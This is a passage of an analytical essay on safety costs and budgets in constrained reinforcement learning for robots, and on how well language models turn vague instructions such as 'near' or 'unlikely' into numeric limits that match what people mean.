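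Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against fixed penalties. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing at all. No formula tells the designer in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. They propose constrained reinforcement learning instead, which keeps the reward for the task separate from a cost for unsafe behaviour. With r for the reward and c for the cost at each step, the aim is to

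maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ B.

Σ adds up the values over an episode, which is one attempt at the task, and E averages over many episodes. B is the budget, which a person chooses.

Ray and colleagues also note that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. For example, a cup two metres from the laptop is no safer in practice than a cup one metre away. A budget can express this saturation point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the robot for reducing the cost.

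Many algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), which acts as an adjustable price. The software maximises

reward − λ × (cost − B).

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot's average cost is 40. The software raises λ, which increases the penalty for each unsafe step, until the robot changes its behaviour. Once the average cost falls below 25, λ falls too and the robot can take more risks for more reward. The average cost therefore tends to settle near 25.

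Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a robot will still be unsafe if its designer writes a bad cost function. They reply that software can learn a cost function from human judgements, as it can a reward function. A learned cost may also be more reusable than a learned reward, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That seems right for striking people, but a learned threshold for "near" would transfer less well, because the right distance depends on the object and the task.

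### Two paths past a laptop

A cost function for the rule about the cup can take several forms. With d for the distance at one step and θ for the threshold:

- The binary cost is 1 if d < θ and 0 otherwise.
- The linear graded cost is max(0, (θ − d)/θ). It is 0 at the threshold and rises to 1 when the cup touches the laptop.
- A smooth graded cost is (s/θ) × ln(1 + e^((θ − d)/s)), where s sets the width of the bend. It is close to the linear cost well inside the limit but has no corner at θ, so it also charges a little just outside the limit.

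Suppose θ is 0.20 m and the robot can take either of two paths. On path A, the cup stays at 0.19 m for 10 steps. On path B, it is at 0.02 m for 2 steps. On both paths, the cup stays outside the limit for all other steps. The smooth cost in the table uses s = 0.02 m and counts only the steps inside the limit.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cost | 10 | 2 | B |
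| Linear graded cost | 0.5 | 1.8 | A |
| Smooth graded cost | 0.97 | 1.8 | A |
| Robustness | −0.01 m | −0.18 m | A |

The binary cost depends only on time inside the limit, so path B ranks better even though it brings the cup within 2 cm of the laptop. If θ is 0.15 m instead, path A no longer breaks the rule. Its binary cost falls to 0 while path B's stays at 2, which reverses the ranking. Any threshold of 0.19 m or less has the same effect, so lowering θ by one centimetre is enough. Path A ranks better on the linear cost and the robustness score with either threshold.

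Smoothness alone does not produce this stability. A designer could also smooth the step in the binary cost into an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^((d − θ)/s)). With θ back at 0.20 m and the same s, each step costs about 0.62 on path A and almost exactly 1 on path B. The totals are 6.2 and 2.0, so path B again has the lower cost. The curve levels off at 1, so it hardly distinguishes a close pass from a near-collision.

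The linear cost still depends on time, so path A would have a higher cost than path B if path A lasted longer than 36 steps. Robustness measures only the worst moment, so a path that stays at 0.03 m for an hour scores better than one that briefly reaches 0.02 m.

The right ranking depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose the main danger is the gripper dropping the cup. By the earlier rough estimate, a full cup moving at 0.5 m/s can wet the laptop from 32 cm away, so a drop would do damage on either path. If the chance of a drop is 1 in 10,000 per step, the risk is 1 in 1,000 on path A and only 1 in 5,000 on path B, so the binary cost ranks the paths correctly. But if the main danger is that the arm misjudges its position by up to 3 cm and knocks the cup into the laptop, only path B is dangerous.

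### What the benchmarks charge for

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced an early and widely used set of simulated tasks for constrained reinforcement learning. A robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangers such as fragile vases and hazard circles painted on the floor. Eighteen of the environments contain such dangers.

By default the costs are binary, so the robot incurs the same cost per step whether it drives through the middle of a hazard circle or clips its edge. Ray and colleagues also combined all the dangers into one signal in their experiments, so hitting two vases in the same step adds no more cost than hitting one. But the rewards are graded, with a bonus for each bit of progress towards the goal.

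Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in an unsafe state on average. They treat this number as the system designer's choice, so Safety Gym doesn't fix one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm kept it closer to the budget but reduced its reward. Averaged over the 18 environments, the algorithm exceeded the budget by only 2.6% as much as it did without constraints, and it earned 24% as much reward.

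In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested a budget of zero in Safety Gym with the same Lagrangian method and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates how strongly to enforce the constraint at each update. Both algorithms still broke the rules after training had settled down. Setting the budget to −1, which no robot can meet, brought CPO's violations down to zero but also removed much of its reward. It made little difference to the Lagrangian method.

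Later benchmarks use both yes-or-no and graded costs. The tasks in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) use binary costs, including one for exceeding a speed limit. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows either an indicator for unsafe states or a continuous function of the distance to the boundary. In a pendulum task in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), the cost is the difference between the pendulum's angle and a reference angle, but only inside the unsafe zone.

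*CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, uses both binary and graded costs. The cost is binary for exceeding a speed limit, leaving the permitted area or touching the ground with a restricted limb. For rising above a height limit, the cost grows with the excess. Hazards have a binary cost if they are solid, and a cost that can grow with depth if the robot can enter them. This makes physical sense because a robot can't partly enter a solid obstacle, although a benchmark could still grade the collision by its speed.

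### Costs for robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a natural-language instruction and directly outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA, training it in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up or do both.

The model in the March 2025 preprint has two costs. The robot cost is 1 at any step in which the robot hits something that could damage its hardware, and 0 otherwise. The object cost is the number of objects unrelated to the task that the robot moves or turns by more than a fixed threshold within the step, capped at 2.

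The object cost therefore has degrees, but they depend on how many objects the robot moves, not how much damage it does. Nudging a vase slightly past the threshold incurs the same cost as sweeping it off the table, though sweeping off ten vases also incurs the same cost as sweeping off two. The formula compares each object's position only with its position one step earlier, so a robot that pushed a vase slowly enough could move it across the whole table without incurring any cost.

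Zhang and colleagues first aim for every movement to have a total cost of zero. They explain that reinforcement learning can't solve this directly, so they limit the average cost instead. They set the limit at 20% of the cost that an earlier model, FLaRe, had reached on the same task. The amount of disturbance the robot may cause is therefore defined relative to FLaRe's record. They report an average safety improvement of 83.58% over FLaRe, with slightly better task performance.

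*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs that another model predicts from imagined future video, so the robot can learn from a spill without causing one. It also places an explicit constraint on those costs.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) starts from a signed margin that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. The cost is the depth of the violation. In a simple task with a simulated car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required distance, like d − θ for the cup.

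For most of their tasks, however, the training software has only camera images and no measured distance. A vision-language model therefore rates each image from 0 to 1 on several questions. For a small wheeled robot, there are five questions with the following weights:

- How close is the nearest obstacle? (5)
- Is the robot moving towards an obstacle? (4)
- Is it touching one? (5)
- How hidden is the obstacle? (2)
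- How much room is there to manoeuvre? (3)

Suppose the ratings for an image are 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, with higher values always meaning more danger. The severity is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 8.2 out of a possible 19. Tayal and Nambi find the severity at which an image stops being safe by comparing the scores with a yes-or-no label recording whether anything unsafe happened in each episode. The margin is zero where the fitted curve gives a 50% chance of an unsafe label.

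The threshold comes from data, but the researchers set the weights by hand as whole numbers. The labels are also coarse. If the robot hits a chair in the last second of an episode, every earlier image counts as unsafe too, including those with no chair nearby.

Across five simulated tasks, Tayal and Nambi's method had an average success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's and about half the safety cost. But the graded signal isn't the only difference between the methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much it contributed.

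### Experiments that change the cost

In a separate test, Tayal and Nambi kept the rest of their method but replaced the graded margin with a binary one, +1 when the robot was safe and −5 when it collided. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation.

| Task | Success, binary | Success, graded | Safety cost, binary | Safety cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
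| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Navigation in simulated homes | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Fetching objects in simulated homes | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that the binary signal "collapses task performance on three of four environments". The table supports this for two of them, the cluttered room and the robot arm. In the homes, the navigation difference is small enough to be chance, since the graded version's success rate varied by about 0.03 between training runs. For fetching, the binary version succeeded more often.

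The safety costs are also mixed. In the cluttered room and with the robot arm, the binary version had less than half the safety cost of the graded one. Tayal and Nambi argue that a binary signal gives information only at the point of collision, so the software treats too many situations as dangerous and the robot learns too little about its task. This explanation fits the low costs and low success rates in those two tasks, but not the result for fetching.

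The two signals in the test also differed in what they measured. The binary signal recorded only collisions, while the graded signal came from a vision-language model that also rated closeness, direction and room to manoeuvre, so it could warn of a collision before one happened. A binary signal that switched on 20 cm before contact might have helped in the same way.

How the software used the signal mattered about as much as whether the signal was graded or binary. When Tayal and Nambi kept the graded margin in the cluttered room but turned it into an ordinary penalty with an adjustable weight, the success rate fell from 0.54 to 0.33, almost as low as with the binary signal.

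He and colleagues came closer to changing only the shape of the cost. They assigned the robot a cost for approaching a hazard, which at each step was either the distance by which it had come closer or a flat 1 for any approach. The Lagrangian method came close to zero violations with both versions, but it earned a good reward with the graded cost and a much lower one with the flat cost. CPO reached zero violations with both and earned little reward with either.

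The two costs also differ in that only the flat version penalizes a robot for keeping the same distance from the hazard, adding 1 at every step even if the robot stands still. This could account for some of the lost reward. Because the experiment is about approaching a hazard, its results may not apply to a cost that starts only at a threshold.

It is unclear whether the usual costs in the same paper are binary or graded. The main text describes them as indicators, but the appendix gives a graded cost for hazard circles, max(0, R − d), where R is the circle's radius and d is the robot's distance from the closest hazard. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether the failures to reach zero violations came from a binary cost.

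None of these experiments varies only the shape of the cost. This is hard to do, partly because a budget means something different for each shape. With θ = 0.20 m and a budget of 2, the binary cost permits 2 steps anywhere inside the limit. The linear cost permits 40 steps at 0.19 m, or about 2 steps at 0.02 m. Researchers who keep the budget at 2 when they change the shape therefore also change how strict the rule is. If they adjust the budget instead, they have to decide how much mild violation is equivalent to a given amount of severe violation.

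### Why use a yes-or-no cost

A binary cost is much easier to audit than a linear one. An inspector can watch a recording, count the steps in which the cup was closer than 20 cm, and compare the total with the budget. A total of 1.8 on the linear scale could come from 36 steps at 19 cm or 2 steps at 2 cm, and the inspector has to check the recording to find out which.

Binary judgements are also easier to collect. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a method that learns the cost function from people's feedback and restricts the cost to 0 or 1 because people find binary safety values simpler to give. Most people could say whether a cup passed too close to their laptop, but would struggle to rate the violation as 0.4 rather than 0.6. Even Tayal and Nambi's graded margin depends on a yes-or-no label for each episode.

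Even when each violation is scored only yes or no, the total reflects some degree of violation because it grows with the number of violations. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) uses such a count because it gives the software more detailed feedback than a single verdict on the whole episode. The robot can learn that 3 violations are better than 30, even before it completes an episode with none.

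But the count doesn't measure severity. The cost is 1 when the robot has brought the cup to 5 cm, and it is still 1 if the robot moves the cup to 10 cm. Backing away doesn't lower the cost until the robot finds a movement, or a series of movements, that takes the cup past 20 cm. The linear cost falls by 0.05 for every centimetre the robot backs away, which gives the learning software a direction to follow.

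The binary and linear costs are both zero until the robot crosses the limit, so neither gives a robot at 21 cm any signal that it is about to cross. A smooth cost does, but it is always above zero, so the robot never quite reaches the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe.

### What a budget can buy

A graded penalty lets a robot trade mild violations for severe ones at a fixed rate. On the linear scale with θ = 0.20 m, one step at 2 cm adds a penalty of 0.9 and one step at 19 cm adds 0.05, so the robot can offset one near-collision by avoiding 18 harmless-looking steps at 19 cm. A robot that became very good at avoiding mild violations would have most of its penalty budget left for a severe one.

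A person who says "keep the cup away from the laptop" has no particular exchange rate between near-collisions and mild violations in mind, so the designer sets one through the slope of the cost. If the linear cost is squared, a step at 2 cm has a cost of 0.81 and a step at 19 cm has a cost of 0.0025, so one near-collision counts as much as 324 mild steps instead of 18. Both formulas have the same threshold and give 1 on contact, so someone who checked only those two values would see no difference.

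Dividing by θ also gives contact with any object the same penalty of 1, whether it is a laptop or a child's hand, unless the designer adds a weight for each.

Because the budget limits the average cost, a robot can also offset a bad trip with good ones. If the budget is 0.5 per trip, a robot that makes nine perfect trips and then holds the cup against the laptop for five steps on the tenth has an average cost of exactly 0.5, so it meets the constraint. A binary cost also allows this offsetting.

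Ray and colleagues mention several constraints that limit such averaging. One caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a certain value. Another caps the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. In the example above, the worst trip costs 5, which would break a limit of 0.5 on the average cost of the worst tenth of trips. A third limits the expected cost in each state separately, so good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for bad behaviour next to the laptop.

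*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the budget with a survival constraint that uses the safety signal at each step. On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark designed around budgets, both versions of the method had substantially lower safety costs than an unconstrained algorithm and still earned competitive rewards. However, a survival constraint and a budget on the total can lead to different judgments about which robot is safe enough.

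Tayal and Nambi avoid much of the trading by using the lowest margin instead of the sum. Their software estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on, giving less weight to the distant future. This estimate is similar to the robustness score for "always". Avoiding a hundred steps at 19 cm can't offset one step at 2 cm, because only the step at 2 cm affects the lowest margin.

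### A hard limit inside a graded zone

A designer can combine the two approaches by using two thresholds. Beyond the outer one, θ_out, the robot pays nothing. Between the two, it pays a cost that rises as the cup comes closer:

cost = (θ_out − d) / (θ_out − θ_in).

No amount of reward justifies a position inside θ_in, so the budget no longer applies there. A safety filter, such as one based on a control barrier function, blocks any command that would move the cup inside θ_in.

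Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "away from the laptop" run from 15 to 40 cm, as in the earlier example. The designer could use those two distances as θ_in and θ_out. Path A, which keeps the cup 19 cm from the laptop for 10 steps, would get a total penalty of 8.4, and a robot would learn to take a wider route if one is available. On path B, the filter would stop the arm well before the cup came within 2 cm of the laptop, so the robot could not make up for a severe violation by avoiding mild ones.

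He and colleagues found some evidence for a graded outer zone. Their software tested many small neural networks, each adding an extra cost to the original one, and kept those that led to the fewest violations. The best network added a cost when the robot was next to a hazard as well as when it was inside one. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations in the task used for the search and in three others.

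When He and colleagues used only the extra cost, violations fell but did not reach zero, so the robot needed the original cost as well. Tripling the safety margin by hand also eliminated violations, but the robot earned much less reward. The extra cost may have left it freer to pass close to a hazard when this was worthwhile.

In these experiments, both zones were still treated as costs during training, and nothing blocked a bad command afterwards. *VLSA* argues that reinforcement learning alone typically makes safety a soft objective, because the robot's behaviour depends on a probabilistic model's output. It proposes enforcing explicit constraints while the robot is running. However, a filter that does this needs measured distances and a model of the arm, whereas a trained policy can work from camera images alone.

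Tayal and Nambi's robot has no filter at run time. During training, their software uses the estimated worst margin, a graded quantity, as a yes-or-no switch. If the estimate is above a small buffer, the robot learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to become safer, and a budget on the average cost still determines how strongly the software pushes it towards safety. This training can produce a safer policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay out of the inner zone.

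Brunke and colleagues' caution setting is similar to a graded outer zone, but it limits speed while the arm is moving, whereas a graded cost affects which path the robot learns.

The two thresholds can also have different justifications. The outer threshold can reasonably be based on how people use "away from", because a robot that goes somewhat inside it causes annoyance more often than damage. The inner threshold should depend on the hazard. For an empty cup, 15 cm may be enough, but for a full cup the 32 cm from the spill estimate would be better. The graded zone would then shrink to the range from 32 to 40 cm, and the filter would block path A as well as path B.

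## Whether models' numbers match what people mean

Engineers who let a language model write a safety limit rely on it to interpret words like "near" and "slowly" roughly as people do. If a nurse says "keep away from the bed" and the model enters 0.5 m, the robot does what she asked only if 0.5 m is far enough for her. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, warns against assuming that vague instructions turn into stable numbers. Supporters of the practice can argue that models picked up human standards for these words by learning them from an enormous amount of human writing.

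The supporters assume that the model will recognise that a word's cut-off changes with the situation, that it will choose a number people would accept in that situation, and that the robot will measure the scene well enough to apply the number. A model could meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### Whether the number moves with the situation

Tabach gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". The model had to answer with a percentage of working time. It gave only five different typical answers for ten words ranging from "slightly" to "drastically". "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "drastically" gave 70%, and "moderately" gave 45%, which is less than "slightly".

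When the prompt stated the current percentage, the model took it into account but often gave less weight to the word. Starting from 0% or 5%, strong words led to values about 40 points higher than weak ones. Starting from 75%, all ten words gave 80%. The model could answer above 80%, since "drastically" raised the value from 89% to about 91%. Starting from 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" each left the value unchanged in all 30 runs.

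Tabach tested only increases, on one model and one office task, so his results don't show whether a robot would ignore "considerably slower", which would be dangerous. He also had no human answers for comparison. People might treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same word too, and he plans a survey to find out.

### Percentages for "likely" and "possible"

Psychologists have spent decades asking people what percentage they attach to words like "likely", so these words allow a much better comparison. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with human averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies.

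On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers tended to be higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

Numbers that are too high can make a safety rule looser or stricter. A user might let a robot carry wine across a rug only if a spill is "unlikely", by which she means a chance of at most 15%. A model that interprets "unlikely" as at most 20% will accept some trips she would have refused. But if her rule requires that the robot be "very likely" to stop in time, a model that assigns too high a number to that phrase will be stricter than she intended.

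Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Mistral-7B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25 on average. Inconsistency is a problem for robots that describe their settings in words, like the driving planner whose model had to leave out the numbers. A passenger who repeated the planner's own description might get a different setting.

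Comparing models' numbers with human averages leaves out how much people disagree. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools human values from several studies into one figure per phrase, such as 85% for "very likely". In one of those studies, the middle half of people's answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, but the paper used only the midpoint, 70%, in its pooling. A model that answered 58% would be 12 points off that midpoint but still within the middle half of people's answers.

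Models' answers may also vary less than people's. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the word "many", the middle half of human answers ran from 40% to 80%, while the middle half of answers from models that reason before answering ran from 30% to 50%. An engineer who asked such a model the same question 20 times and got similar answers might conclude that the word has a fairly precise meaning, even though people differ widely.

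### Small models and a stated cut-off

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested distance words directly in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, using questions about wards (small electoral districts) in British cities. They counted two wards as "close" if they were at most 47.76 km apart, the average distance between wards in their data.

In one test, the prompt included the distances and this cut-off, so the model only had to compare numbers. For example, if three wards are 20, 60 and 90 km from a fourth, only the first counts as close. The best model, Qwen3-8B, got 66.7% of the three-option distance questions right, compared with 33% for guessing. It answered both a question and its opposite correctly in 44.7% of cases, compared with about 11% for guessing. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was mostly around 50%, no better than guessing.

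The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B, and four sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They are all small compared with the 27-billion-parameter model used in CORE, the system that writes rules from camera images.

Larger models did much better in similar tests. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) had models follow a path through a small map described in words. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 scored almost zero, while GPT-4 got 71% right on a square grid. In the self-agreement test by Petridis and colleagues, the average error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

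The result for Qwen3-8B should therefore worry engineers who want a small model that can run on the robot, but it is weak evidence about large models. Engineers can avoid the problem by having the model supply only the cut-off and leaving the comparison to ordinary code, as Feng and colleagues' safety filter does.

Radouane and colleagues also estimated each model's cut-off for "close" from its answers to questions that did not state one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 16.8 km from yes-or-no questions and 43.2 km from three-option questions. If the same happens with "near the bed", an engineer who rewrites the prompt to make the answers easier to process could change the limit by a factor of two or more.

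Neither estimate is necessarily wrong, since many people in Manchester would say that a place 30 km away isn't close. The study took its 47.76 km cut-off from the map, not from people's judgements, so it can't show whether a model's cut-off is too strict.

The estimates also rose sharply when the questions covered the whole United States. For Llama 3.1 8B, the yes-or-no estimate went from 16.8 to 1,824 km. The estimate for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 47 to 1,293 km, even though that model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance on either map. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from the method rather than from models adapting "close" to the scale of the map. The method looks for the crossing point between the distances a model labeled close and those it labeled far, so the crossing point will be higher if all the distances in the questions are longer.

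### How far apart are the lamp and the bench?

Even a perfect limit of 30 cm won't protect the laptop if the robot estimates that the cup is 40 cm away when it is 25 cm away. *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models measure distances in video. Its benchmark, OpenBench, has 8,736 questions about videos filmed from a cart on campuses and in parks, plazas and shopping malls. Stereo cameras and a laser scanner on the cart measured the true distances.

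An answer's score is the share of ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, that its error falls within. If two objects are 4 m apart and the model's answer is 4.9 m, the error is 22.5%. That is within six of the ten limits, so the answer scores 60%.

On 30 questions about the distance between two objects, five people scored an average of 39.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.8% and GPT-5 25.3%. The people had first studied 20 sample questions with answers. A score of 40% would mean an error of 30 to 35% if all of a person's answers were off by the same percentage. The best model came fairly close to people, but neither was accurate enough to enforce a safety limit by eye.

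People and models differed much more when objects had unusual sizes. Wu, Wang and colleagues built 20 simulated rooms and made a second version of each with objects of the wrong size, such as a tiny bathtub or an oversized plant. The layout and camera positions stayed the same.

| | Object size, normal rooms | Object size, altered rooms | Distance, normal rooms | Distance, altered rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
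| People | 62.5% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 29.7% | 37.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.5% | 28.3% | 43.0% | 33.0% |

The models seem to recognise an object and then give its usual size. When shown a bed built at one-third scale, Gemini estimated its length as 1.9 m, and it gave the same answer with a real cat in the picture for comparison. A household robot could make this mistake with a child's chair or a half-litre mug. If it took the mug for an ordinary cup, it would underestimate how far spilled coffee could spread.

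Wu, Wang and colleagues also asked the same questions without the videos. Averaged over several types of question, people's scores fell by 22.6 points and Gemini's by 12.4, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely more on text than on visual input. On distance questions, though, Gemini's score fell by 16.2 points and people's by 13.5, so Gemini used the video at least as much as people did for this task.

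In a final test, two models received the positions of both objects, the camera's movement and the formula for combining them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B each scored 98.8%, compared with less than 20% when they had the formula but had to get the measurements from the video. Large models can clearly calculate with distances once they have them. The models tested all date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at measuring distances from video, but a robot with a depth camera can already measure them directly.

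The measuring problem therefore matters most in systems that estimate distance from images alone. In Tayal and Nambi's training method, for example, a vision-language model rates how close the nearest obstacle is, and an error in that rating directly affects the safety cost.

### The same rule in the same scene

The most direct test would have people and a model set a limit for the same rule in the same scene. Bastin and colleagues came close to this when they compared GPT-4's caution factors with people's, but those factors aren't distances.

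*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models use words such as "this" and "that" at the distances a household robot deals with. People choose between these words partly by how far away an object is. None of the models reproduced the way people's choices change with distance, and some hardly changed their choices at all. For Gemma 3 4B in English, the mismatch was 0.26 at 25 cm, 0.68 at 1.5 m and 0.72 at 2.75 m, where 0 is a perfect match. However, Gemma 3 4B is a small model, and choosing between "this" and "that" differs from setting a safety limit.

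A high accuracy figure is weak evidence that a model's numbers match what people mean unless those numbers were compared with people's answers. Feng and colleagues judged 52 of 60 constraints correct but did not collect a range of acceptable distances. Suppose they had asked 100 people how far a robot should stay from a patient's bed, and the middle 80 answers ran from 0.6 to 1.5 m. A model that wrote 0.5 m and one that wrote 1 m would both have named the right object and the right type of rule, and both numbers look sensible. But a robot that followed the 0.5 m rule would come too close for at least 90 of the 100 people.

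A single reference distance would not solve this. If the researchers had chosen 1 m as the correct answer, they would have had to mark 0.9 m as wrong or decide how much error to allow, and they could only decide that by knowing how much people's answers vary. Repeating the same 12 instructions five times doesn't help either. This measures the model's consistency, but a model that misjudges "near" for beds will probably misjudge it all five times.

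Correlations can also hide errors. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) reports how strongly models' placements of things on scales such as "happens slowly" to "happens suddenly" correlate with those of 40 people. A model that halved every distance between the human placements would still have a perfect correlation. Similarly, Tabero's robot arm got the order of "lightly" and "forcefully" right but the forces wrong.

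### Does the limit only need to be cautious?

Defenders of model-written limits can reply that a safety limit doesn't have to match what people mean. If people would accept anything from 15 to 40 cm between the cup and the laptop, a model-written limit of 60 cm is larger than what they mean but still keeps the laptop dry. An engineer could also multiply all the model's distances by a safety factor.

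This reply works when there is plenty of space. But in a hospital corridor 2.4 m wide, a bed 1 m wide against one wall leaves 1.4 m, so a robot 0.5 m wide can stay at most 0.9 m from the bed. If the nurse would be happy with 0.6 m and the model writes 1 m, the robot can't get through, which is itself a safety problem if it is carrying medicine.

Feng and colleagues' robot also followed its vague instructions without always reaching its goal, although the failures came from the perception software and the filter, not from the model's distances.

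The safety factor also has to be larger if the model is less accurate. Suppose people want 30 cm, and the model's answers centre on 30 cm but are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the engineer has to multiply every answer by about 1.95 to get at least 30 cm in 95% of scenes, which raises the typical limit to 59 cm. If the model is typically off by a factor of only 1.2, multiplying by 1.35 is enough, and the typical limit is about 40 cm. A model that matches people better leaves the robot more room to work at the same level of safety.

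To choose that factor, the engineer has to know how far the model's answers are from people's, so even the cautious approach depends on human data. The approach also works only when it is clear which direction is more cautious, and for "hold the glass gently" it isn't clear.

### An experiment with people's answers

Researchers could settle much of this dispute with an experiment on about 60 scenes, pairing each of 12 rules with five situations. For the rule about the cup, the situations might be an empty cup, a full one, a cup with a lid, a closed laptop and a crowded desk. Other rules would cover speed and force.

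The raters should include people who would live or work with such robots, such as nurses and older adults. If 200 people each judged 30 scenes, every scene would get 100 answers. For distances, a robot would move the cup towards the laptop until the rater said "stop". For half the raters, the cup would start too close and the robot would move it away until they said it was far enough, because the order may change the answer, as it did with Raffman's blue and green shades. To judge force, raters would have to feel the robot's push.

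The models would judge the same scenes in two versions, one with all the measurements written out and one with only camera images. A model that did well on the first and badly on the second would have trouble with measuring rather than with the meaning of "near". Comparing a full cup with an empty one would show whether the model changes its limit in the same direction as people, and by how much. Each question should appear in several wordings because the format mattered so much for Llama 3.1 8B.

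For each scene, the researchers would take the range that contains the middle 80% of human answers. With L and U for the ends of that range and m for the model's answer, the miss would be

- ln(L / m) if m is below L,
- 0 if m is between L and U,
- ln(m / U) if m is above U.

The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so a 10 cm error counts for more with a cup than with a forklift. If the human range is 15 to 40 cm, a model that gives 10 cm and one that gives 60 cm both miss by a factor of 1.5 and score 0.41. The researchers should report limits that are too small separately from those that are too large, because a small limit risks getting a laptop wet, while a large one risks blocking the robot's arm. They should also test each limit in a simulator to see whether the robot can still finish its task.

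By definition, about 20% of individual people's answers would fall outside the range, so a model whose answers fell outside it in 12 of the 60 scenes would do about as well as a typical person. At that sample size, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish such a model from one that misses the range 40% of the time, but not from one that misses it 25% of the time.

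Some scenes may split the raters into two groups. People's answers for "possible" split this way, with one group near 0% and another near 50%. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the word's unstable meaning may explain why several leading models became less consistent when they had to explain their answers. If half the raters wanted the cup 10 cm from the laptop and half wanted 50 cm, a model's answer of 30 cm would fall inside the range even though no rater chose it. The researchers should therefore publish every answer as well as the range, and the robot would do better to ask its user in a scene like this.

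## How a wrong threshold goes unnoticed and how to find it

Suppose a user says "keep the cup away from the laptop" and would not accept any distance below 30 cm, but the software sets the threshold θ to 15 cm. The training penalty applies only below 15 cm, the safety filter activates only at 15 cm, and the test software counts only steps below 15 cm as violations. If the robot carries the cup past the laptop at 16 cm on a thousand trips, the tests will show no violations, even though it broke the user's rule on every trip.

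Write θ* for the smallest distance the user would accept. If θ is smaller than θ*, then

steps that break the user's rule = (steps with d < θ) + (steps with θ ≤ d < θ*).

The test software counts only the steps with d < θ. A good filter reduces that count to zero but doesn't limit how long the robot spends between 15 and 30 cm. The filter may even increase that time, because a robot that can no longer pass at 10 cm will often pass at 16 cm instead.

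The 15 cm limit can be wrong even if the user has no exact θ* in mind. If the acceptable cut-offs range from 25 to 40 cm, 15 cm is too low, even though the test record looks perfect.

A wrong threshold can also go unnoticed in a mathematical guarantee. With the control barrier function h = d − θ, engineers can prove that a cup that starts outside the limit stays outside it, and the proof works for any θ. If an engineer typed 1.5 cm instead of 15 cm, the proof would still be valid, but the limit would provide almost no protection.

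### What zero violations can show

In Brunke and colleagues' system, a language model labels the hazards and the software draws forbidden regions from those labels. With the full filter on, the arm spent 0% of its time in violation. The researchers measured violations against those same regions and the arm's collision and joint limits.

The finding of zero violations in 40 trajectories is still informative about the filter. The person steering the arm gave the filter plenty to correct, and the software recalculated the arm's command 45 times a second and kept the gripper out of every region it had drawn. But 40 trajectories are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if they were a random sample of future use, violations could still occur in 7% of trajectories.

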